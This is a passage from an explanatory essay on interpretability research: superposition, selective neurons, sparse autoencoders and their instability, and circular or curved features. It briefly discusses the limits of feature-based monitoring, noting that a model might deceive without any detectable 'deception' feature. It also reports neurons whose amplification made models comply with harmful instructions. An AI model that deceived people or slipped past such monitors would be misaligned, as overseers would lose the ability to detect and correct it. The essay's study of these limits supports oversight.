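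The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k², while methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width roughly proportional to k. When many concepts are active, a probe that works on ordinary inputs may therefore have much less margin than the geometry suggests.

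### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only stored features and read them back. Later layers also have to combine them, and the standard test problem for this is logical AND. Given a set of on/off features, the network must compute, for every pair, whether both are on. A single neuron can do this for one pair with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, this method needs 499,500 neurons for them.

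A hand-built example shows how neurons can share such work. Suppose a network has to check whether a capital matches a country, and there are eight correct pairs. Each pair has a three-digit binary number from 000 to 111, so Paris and France are both 101, and Rome and Italy are both 100. The network has six neurons, one for each value of each digit. The neuron for "first digit 1" receives input from the four capitals and four countries whose numbers start with 1, and it is active only when one of those capitals and one of those countries are both present. Paris and France activate three neurons. Paris and Italy activate only two, because their last digits differ. The network accepts a pair if three neurons are active.

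This scheme needs 2 × log₂N neurons for N pairs, so 20 neurons can handle 1,024 pairs. But each neuron serves half of the pairs, so switching one off makes the network reject half of the correct answers.

There is also a solution with two neurons. Each capital has a different positive number, and its country has the negative of that number, so a correct pair adds up to zero. One neuron is active if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, so any activity means a mismatch. This works for any number of pairs, but the neurons' activity doesn't identify which pair was present, so a later layer couldn't use it to look up the currency. A network that does a lot with few neurons may be using a shortcut like this rather than representing every item in superposition.

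*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) presents an efficient general solution to the AND problem. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with its bias set so that it becomes active when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both features are on. If they are, all of those neurons are active. If A and C are on but B is off, only the few neurons that also connect to C are active, so the average stays close to zero.

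Hänni and colleagues show that a network can check, for every pair among m features, whether both are on, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3), even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. With one neuron per pair, the number would grow as m². Their construction relies on the features being sparse, meaning that few are on at once. Errors could grow from layer to layer, so they insert extra layers to correct them. They cite weak evidence of similar error correction in GPT-2 small, an early language model, whose output barely changes when its activations are changed slightly. Their proofs apply to on/off features in very large networks, and they accept that many real features may be neither on/off nor sparse.

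They proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, before any training, a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of features. An engineer therefore can't assume that a network uses everything a probe can read from it. For example, a probe might detect "French and deceptive" in a model that doesn't use that combination.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how far this sharing can go and derives a lower bound on network size by counting. If one network design can carry out many different tasks depending on its weights, the weights must contain enough information to specify the task. For example, a million features can be put in 1,000,000! different orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a network design that can produce any of these orders needs at least 2.3 million weights,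 or a square matrix about 1,500 neurons wide.

More generally, they showed that for a broad class of problems, a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many. Their construction for the AND problem comes close to this limit. The number of weights therefore limits what a network can do long before it runs out of nearly perpendicular directions, and also limits how far anyone can shrink a model without losing some of its abilities.

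These results show what is possible, but training may produce something else. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the AND problem, whereas both mathematical constructions are sparse. It also argues that some earlier toy models make it hard to distinguish true computation in superposition from other ways of fitting a task into fewer neurons.

### When networks learn selective units

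Research in psychology gives a reason to expect networks to use separate neurons for separate concepts. When a network holds several items at once, their overlapping patterns can become ambiguous, as with Földiák's ghost items. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. Bowers and colleagues argued in 2014 that this is why some neurons in the cortex respond to one item, and showed that networks learn such selective units when they have to activate several items at the same time.

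Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, then looked for selective units in networks that handle one item at a time. They generated 500 inputs of 500 bits each, in ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that was always on, and the other bits were partly random. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to produce a 50-bit distributed code for each class. Gale and colleagues counted a hidden unit as selective if its activations for one class were completely separate from those for all the others, which has about a 4 in 10⁷¹ chance of happening at random.

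All the networks reached 100% accuracy, and usually between 0 and 10% of their hidden units were selective. Scrambling the blocks that members of a class shared reduced the number of selective units, which reached zero once about 40% of the bits in each block were switched off. The number also fell sharply when the output had one unit per class, perhaps because a local code at the output made further local codes unnecessary.

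Gale and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. The networks had 18 selective units on average without dropout, slightly fewer with 20% dropout, 21 with 50%, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. The researchers suggest that local codes can cope well with this kind of damage. When 20% of units are missing, a fully distributed code always loses some information, but a single selective unit is unaffected 80% of the time, and a network can keep several copies of it.

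This shows that ordinary training can produce selective units, but it supports the argument about ambiguity only indirectly, because the networks never had to represent two classes at once. The task also made localisation easy, since there were only ten classes, often with hundreds of hidden units available, and each class had a built-in feature that identified it. A unit that responds to one class may also be just one of many that the network uses to recognise that class.

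The ambiguity argument fits the toy model of superposition. In the two-feature case, sharing causes error only when both features are active. A network therefore has lower error if it separates concepts that often occur together and overlaps those that rarely do. But an attacker can put rarely combined concepts into the same input, which is one reason researchers suspect that superposition contributes to adversarial examples.

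### Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes, so they are not always a sign of superposition.

The rotated code described earlier has polysemantic neurons but no superposition. Something similar can happen when a network multiplies two quantities. Since xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, a natural method is to have some neurons respond to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who tested the "sum" neurons would find that they respond to both x and y, which might look like two unrelated concepts. This isn't superposition, because two dimensions are enough to represent two quantities. A neuron may also seem polysemantic when it responds to a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise.

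For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions instead of neurons. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about their cause. Testing this hypothesis in a real model requires estimating the model's features, which is much harder than looking at neurons.

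Whether an engineer can remove one feature without disturbing others depends on why the network spreads its features over many neurons. A change of axes can separate all the features in a rotated code but not in superposition, where removing one feature disturbs others. The disturbance can be small. When two directions overlap by 0.1, removing one weakens the reading of the other by 1%. In the two-feature example, however, both features share a single dimension, so removing one removes both.

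### Does the size of the model matter?

Research supports part of Schulz's remark on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast about compression in small models and redundancy in large ones.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks and varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights towards zero. Lower weight decay leaves more features stored. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower error. When the networks stored nearly all the features, error was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

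They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions that the readout uses for different tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling a model's width m about halves it, which fits Schulz's claim about compression. The part of the models' error that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the −1 that the toy model predicts.

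But the number of concepts may grow with the model, while the vocabulary of tokens stays about the same size. A wider model could use its extra room to represent more concepts instead of separating the existing ones. In Guo and colleagues' toy networks, the number of features per dimension rose with width up to the critical width. Beyond it, every feature was already stored, so the number per dimension fell. A very small model may therefore lack a concept altogether instead of holding it in compressed form. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka that found signs of this when training narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width, the narrow models' error stopped improving, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

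Neither group tested redundancy. Less overlap between concepts makes each one easier to read, but it doesn't give the model a spare copy if one fails. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition across the models they studied, so the results don't suggest that concepts stop overlapping in large models. They also note that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which doesn't make more room within each layer.

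They also propose training methods that encourage superposition, which a security engineer might not welcome. Since superposition lowers error, these methods are meant to let smaller models match the performance of larger ones.

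## Can a concept be found in one neuron or one direction?

Even if a network benefits from sharing neurons between concepts, some concepts may still have their own neuron, and researchers found apparent examples early. In 2011, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled images and found a neuron that responded to faces. In 2014, Bolei Zhou and colleagues trained a network to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms, and found neurons that had learned to detect particular objects. In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a language model on product reviews and found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

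If a single neuron responds to a concept, an engineer could read that neuron with no extra tool. But the network might not depend on that neuron.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested that dependence in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They scored each unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation for the class it responds to most and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6, and one active only for cats scores 1. They then switched off units one at a time and measured how each removal affected the network's accuracy.

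A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

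Networks that generalised better depended less on single units. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and switched off their units in random order. The five networks with the lowest error on new images lost less accuracy than the five with the highest. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, were more fragile than networks trained on the true ones. The researchers' explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a unit picked at random is more likely to matter. They tested directions that mix many neurons only by adding random noise, which again did more harm to the networks that had memorised.

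These results don't show that selective neurons are useless. The study measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for smaller features such as an ear or a stripe. Switching off one unit at a time also understates the importance of any unit that has a duplicate, and dropout encourages duplication. In the same study, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units switched off exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly.

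### Small sets of neurons in language models

Later researchers often started from a behaviour and looked for the smallest set of neurons that could explain it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this for hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six open models and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to spot wrong answers, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly ten of about 459,000 MLP neurons did.

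On new trivia questions, these classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Gao and colleagues also asked the models about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The classifiers using selected neurons beat those using random neurons in five models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they were right only 43% of the time, worse than the classifier using random neurons.

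A few neurons can be enough to predict hallucination even if many are involved. The penalty makes the classifier drop any neuron that only repeats information from another. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using randomly chosen neurons scored 81% on the invented questions, so at least some of the information is spread across many neurons.

The selected neurons affect more than false answers. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by up to three, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, to give up a right answer when the user objected and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers attribute all of these to a single tendency to comply with the user at the expense of truth or safety. The neurons might instead serve several concepts. Either way, an engineer who suppressed them to reduce hallucination would change other behaviour too.

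Predicting a behaviour from some neurons is easier than showing that those neurons produce it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to show causation in a simple task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("the secretaries near the cars *have*"). They ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice, left the highest-ranked ones active and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted once for each token position where they mattered, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Fixing only those neurons instead removed nearly all of the preference. The attention heads kept running in both cases, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

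The result depends on which numbers count as neurons. Earlier work often used the output of the MLP, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP and needed sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. This fits the idea of a privileged basis, which the activations inside the MLP have and its output lacks.

They also found a case where one neuron had a large effect. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons passed the researchers' threshold for influence. They picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions fitted a step in the reasoning, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. Because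 this worked for many states, the neuron seems to control what kind of answer the model gives, and the knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas must be somewhere else.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Many concepts have no single neuron that represents them. An engineer with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe to find a direction for it. Sparse autoencoders are meant for the harder case where nobody has a list of the network's concepts.

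The autoencoder has two parts. In the notation of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the encoder takes the activations h of one layer and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc).

The list z has one number for each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the dictionary is much larger than the layer. For GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used 16,384 features. The function σ, often a ReLU, sets most of the numbers in z to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the few that remain:

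ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength in z. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and α sets how much it counts.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, for a penalty of 7α, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone, for a penalty of 5α. Training therefore favours the single direction. It also has to keep every direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

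The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With α = 1, the total loss in this example is lowest when the strength is 4.5, although the true value is 5. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input, a method called TopK.

This calculation does not involve meaning, so each feature still needs a label. Researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect passages where the feature is active and ask a language model what they have in common. To check the label, they can ask a language model to predict from it which passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

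Some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other labels are too broad. A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

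A good label doesn't prove that the network has learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing, and some of the features still got high label scores. A feature that responds to a particular word can arise from the input text alone.

### Are learned directions easier to understand than neurons?

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) made the method prominent. It split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. One of its authors rated 162 neurons and features and found the features much easier to interpret. In 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance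 in the activations unexplained.

One author's ratings are weak evidence. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger test with people who had no stake in the answer. They took 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier, and found a learned direction to compare with each one. For each neuron, they applied matrix factorisation, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that allows no negative numbers, to the layer's activations for the 300 images that activated the neuron most strongly. This produced ten directions, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest.

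In an experiment with 138 participants, each person saw images for either neurons or learned directions, but not both. In each trial, one panel showed nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and another showed nine that barely activated it. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the first panel. Participants chose correctly 83.5% of the time for learned directions and 78.8% for neurons.

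Participants could sometimes succeed without seeing the pattern. If the weakly activating images included monkeys, for instance, participants could rule out the new image of a monkey. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 133 participants, in which both panels showed similar categories of object as far as possible. Participants scored 85.1% for learned directions and 76.2% for neurons. If we assume that people guess when they can't see a pattern, they saw one in about 70% of trials for learned directions and 52% for neurons.

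The advantage grew in deeper layers. The learned directions also had more effect on the network's output in all but the earliest group of layers, judging by how much its score for an answer fell when the researchers hid the relevant part of the image. The 2026 version of the study, which includes a second network (VGG16) and covers 481 participants in total, had the same overall result.

As the researchers acknowledge, people can see that nine pictures have something in common without understanding what the network does with it. The result also may not carry over to autoencoders or newer models. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where sparse autoencoder features from several vision transformers would be active in a new image. Features from self-supervised and foundation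 models were consistently harder to understand than those from models trained on labelled images.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same layer, several specific features may replace one general feature. For example, a small dictionary might have a single feature for legal citations, while a larger one has separate features for different courts. The number of directions a concept appears to have therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

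Paulo and Belrose describe a related fault called absorption. In their example, one feature represents words that start with L and another represents the token "lion". We would expect both to activate on "lion", but the feature for words that start with L may not.

The sparsity penalty can explain why. Suppose the network represents "starts with L" and "lion" along two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. On the word "lion", two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the autoencoder learns a lion direction halfway between the two, one feature with a strength of √2 rebuilds the same activations. This lowers the penalty to about 1.41, and the "starts with L" feature then responds to every L word except "lion".

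Suppose one feature responds to phishing emails in general but misses fake delivery notices because another feature has absorbed them. A security engineer would have trouble noticing this exception, because the general feature's label and most of its examples would look right. The network itself might represent all phishing along one direction, in which case the gap would exist only in the dictionary.

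### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary lists the features that a network really uses, retraining the autoencoder should produce the same list. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds, which set the autoencoder's starting weights, and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose reached a different conclusion with larger dictionaries and the newer TopK method.

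"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random seed changed. Each feature in one dictionary was paired with a feature in the other, and the pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. This isn't a strict test, since it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between the paired directions. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were. Many of the features found in only one run had good labels, so a single run misses features that a person could have understood.

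Gerasimov and colleagues examined what the unstable features are. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the dictionary was smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and only the decoder directions had to match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder (JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold):

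| Type | Average features active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type with the most reproducible features left the most variance unexplained. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable.

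The unstable features had less effect on the model. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features. This still did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space each time, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features had. Different runs seem to produce different axes for the same region. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in almost every run, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only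 about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

The finding is reassuring for explaining a model's typical behaviour, but less so for security. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A concept that matters only in a rare attack would contribute almost nothing to the average prediction error, so a feature's small effect on that average isn't a good reason to ignore it.

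### Simple baselines

A dictionary with these faults could still be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Some probes used 16 or 128 autoencoder features, and others applied one of five standard methods, such as logistic regression, to the raw activations.

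For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then tested it on new data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options made the average result slightly worse. The researchers had expected these probes to help most when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, but on average the probes did not help in any of these conditions. When the test data differed from the training data, as in the French example, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

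An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for features on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, feature probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That figure rose to 19.6% when feature probes could use every token in the text but ordinary probes could not. It fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token.

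Features had some successes. One responded to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly marked as grammatical, and it was more accurate than logistic regression on those sentences. The researchers call their study one data point rather than a verdict on the whole method. The study also tests only the detection of known concepts, for which an engineer has labelled examples. An autoencoder might still reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for.

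Research from 2026 remains divided over whether to use neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Gerasimov and colleagues call sparse autoencoders a central tool. They built a more reproducible dictionary by pooling the features that recurred across runs, with little loss of accuracy. Arora and colleagues found that they needed no more neurons than autoencoder features to do the same job. They advise researchers to try neurons first, because using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error.

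Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, object that nobody has established how a sparse autoencoder's features relate to human concepts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a language model's activations are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of each concept given the text. Their method is designed to recover those log-probabilities, and they report advantages over sparse autoencoders. One of the assumptions is that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts lie behind it, which is hard to accept for ambiguous or deliberately misleading text. Advantages over sparse autoencoders also don't show that the method would outperform a simple probe.

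### How localised the concepts are

An autoencoder produces sparse directions because its training rewards them, and it would do so even for a random network, so their existence is poor evidence that a network's concepts are localised. Better evidence is that many directions reappear from one training run to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of the TopK features in trained GPT-2 were stable in this sense, and that removing them did the most damage. When they repeated the test on GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply. The stable features in the trained model therefore probably correspond to something localised in the network.

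The autoencoder's failures are equally poor evidence that concepts are spread out. Logistic regression on raw activations reads a single direction, so wherever it did well, one direction was enough to read the concept, whether or not the dictionary contained that direction. This doesn't show that the network uses the direction, but it does mean that a missing or unreliable feature may be a fault of the dictionary alone.

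For the unstable features, the evidence points to something between the two extremes, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole layer but no special direction within it. Such a region still limits where an engineer has to look, though some features may need several dimensions at once. Removing one unstable feature would remove one arbitrary direction and leave most of the region intact.

Most features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had no closely matching neuron, yet 200 neurons were enough to handle verb agreement. These results need not conflict, because a task can depend on a small set of neurons without any one of them representing a concept. The same neurons may also help represent other concepts on other inputs. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

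How localised a concept is also depends on how broadly someone defines it. The English phrase "living room" had its own feature, but the concept of a living room across languages did not depend on that feature alone. "Deception" is far broader, covering lies, omissions and flattery in every language the model can process. An engineer would probably find several directions for it and have trouble knowing when the list was complete. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

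## Are some concepts spread in ways that no single direction captures?

If every concept in a model had its own direction, an engineer could in principle list them all. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions that assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay that gives Smith's own views rather than the company's. Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent some or many features as directions, which is the weak version of the claim. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way.

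Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often also assume that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. If both assumptions hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model, and engineers could check its safety by searching the catalogue for dangerous features. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed a strategy of this kind, called enumerative safety.

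### Smith's objections

One problem is that there is no fixed list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or several, one for each breed. A large enough dictionary could also learn a feature for every combination of colour and shape, which would hide that the model represents colours and shapes separately.

Some features may also make sense only as part of a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter of the repetitions. The counter is necessary for the program to work but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a network had a similar counter, a researcher would struggle to label it from the texts that activate it.

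Smith's most serious objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might choose a move because a search 200 moves deep gave that move the best expected result. The preference comes from the whole search, and the reasons for it may not be stored in any single place. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it had the goal of reproducing but doesn't represent that goal internally. A model that deceived people in this way might have no "deception" entry in its catalogue.

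These examples show only what is possible, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Still, the examples limit what a catalogue of features can prove. Finding a deception feature is evidence that the model represents deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model won't deceive.

### The case for directions

There is good reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions, because neurons, attention heads and the readout all start with weighted sums, which measure their input along a direction. The next layer can use a concept stored this way immediately, while a more complicated code would need extra neurons to decode it. Researchers have also found many directions, including one for refusal, that change a model's behaviour when added to or removed from its activations.

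Directions can also combine to define more complicated concepts. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats a concept as the region where activations pass a threshold along each of several directions, one for each attribute. For "bird", the attributes might be "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly". Xiong reports evidence for this structure in words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, although a language model supplied the attributes and decided which words had them.

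A concept that depends on two directions may have no single direction that captures it. Suppose a model has one direction for "asks for a password" and another for "impersonates someone", and a message counts as phishing if it scores at least 1 on both. A message at (1, 1) is phishing, while a genuine login page at (3, 0), a parody at (0, 3) and a weather report at (0, 0) are not. The phishing message is the average of the other three points, so its score along any direction is the average of their scores and cannot be higher than all three. A monitor would need both original directions and a rule for combining them, though it would still be using directions to detect the concept.

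### Days on a circle

Other features don't divide into separate directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that never occur together, as dog breeds might. An irreducible feature needs two or more dimensions at once.

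The days of the week are their main example. Place day k at angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0, so that its coordinates are x = cos(2πk/7) and y = sin(2πk/7). Adding three days turns the point through 6π/7, or about 154 degrees:

x′ = −0.901x − 0.434y

y′ = 0.434x − 0.901y

Adding three days moves Tuesday, at (0.623, 0.782), to Friday, at (−0.901, −0.434). Each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones. Sunday has the same x as Tuesday, but three days after Sunday is Wednesday, whose x is −0.223. The starting x alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the answer is Friday or Wednesday.

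No choice of direction lets a rule of the form ar + b add three days to every day of the week. Suppose each day has a position r on a line, and adding three days replaces r with ar + b. Applying the rule seven times adds 21 days, which is three weeks, so every day must return to where it started. That requires a⁷ = 1, so a = 1, and then 7b = 0, so b = 0. The rule would therefore leave every day where it was. A network could still use a single line with a nonlinear rule. For example, with the days numbered 0 to 6, it could add three and then subtract seven if the total is more than six.

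Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and the rebuilt activations for each formed a circle in calendar order. The autoencoder had divided each circle among several features, so a researcher who examined the features one by one could have missed the circle.

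They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the circles too. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations with those for the other day. These models therefore use the starting day's position on the circle to produce the answer.

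Models don't necessarily rotate the circle to find the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. It used the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one MLP, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

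To compute the sum, the model represents numbers partly by their positions on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 has the same position as 4 and 24. The calculation therefore uses two-dimensional features, but not the ones a researcher would expect from the weekday circle.

### Counting characters along a curve

Text in emails and source code often has a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51 and not fit.

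Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. A dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's had ten features along the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two were active at a time. They explain the curve as a compromise, because giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions, while a single direction would crowd neighbouring counts together.

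A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variance. A probe can score well by finding a direction along which the curve mostly rises and ignoring its bends, so this result doesn't show that the model keeps the count on one direction. The model uses the bends to estimate how many characters remain in the line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

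Whether this refutes the strong claim depends partly on what counts as a feature. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same structure as ten features and as one curve, and say the first description imposes a "complexity tax" by breaking the model into many small pieces. A catalogue based on that description would have ten entries for one quantity. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space. They propose that activations are sums of many low-dimensional features, some of which need more than one dimension.

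I think that amended claim fits the evidence better than the claim that each concept has one direction, but it may not cover everything. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent their estimates of a mean and a spread. The surface for both quantities was not a simple sum of a curve for the mean and a curve for the spread. So far this work covers only numerical tasks.

### Steering along a curve

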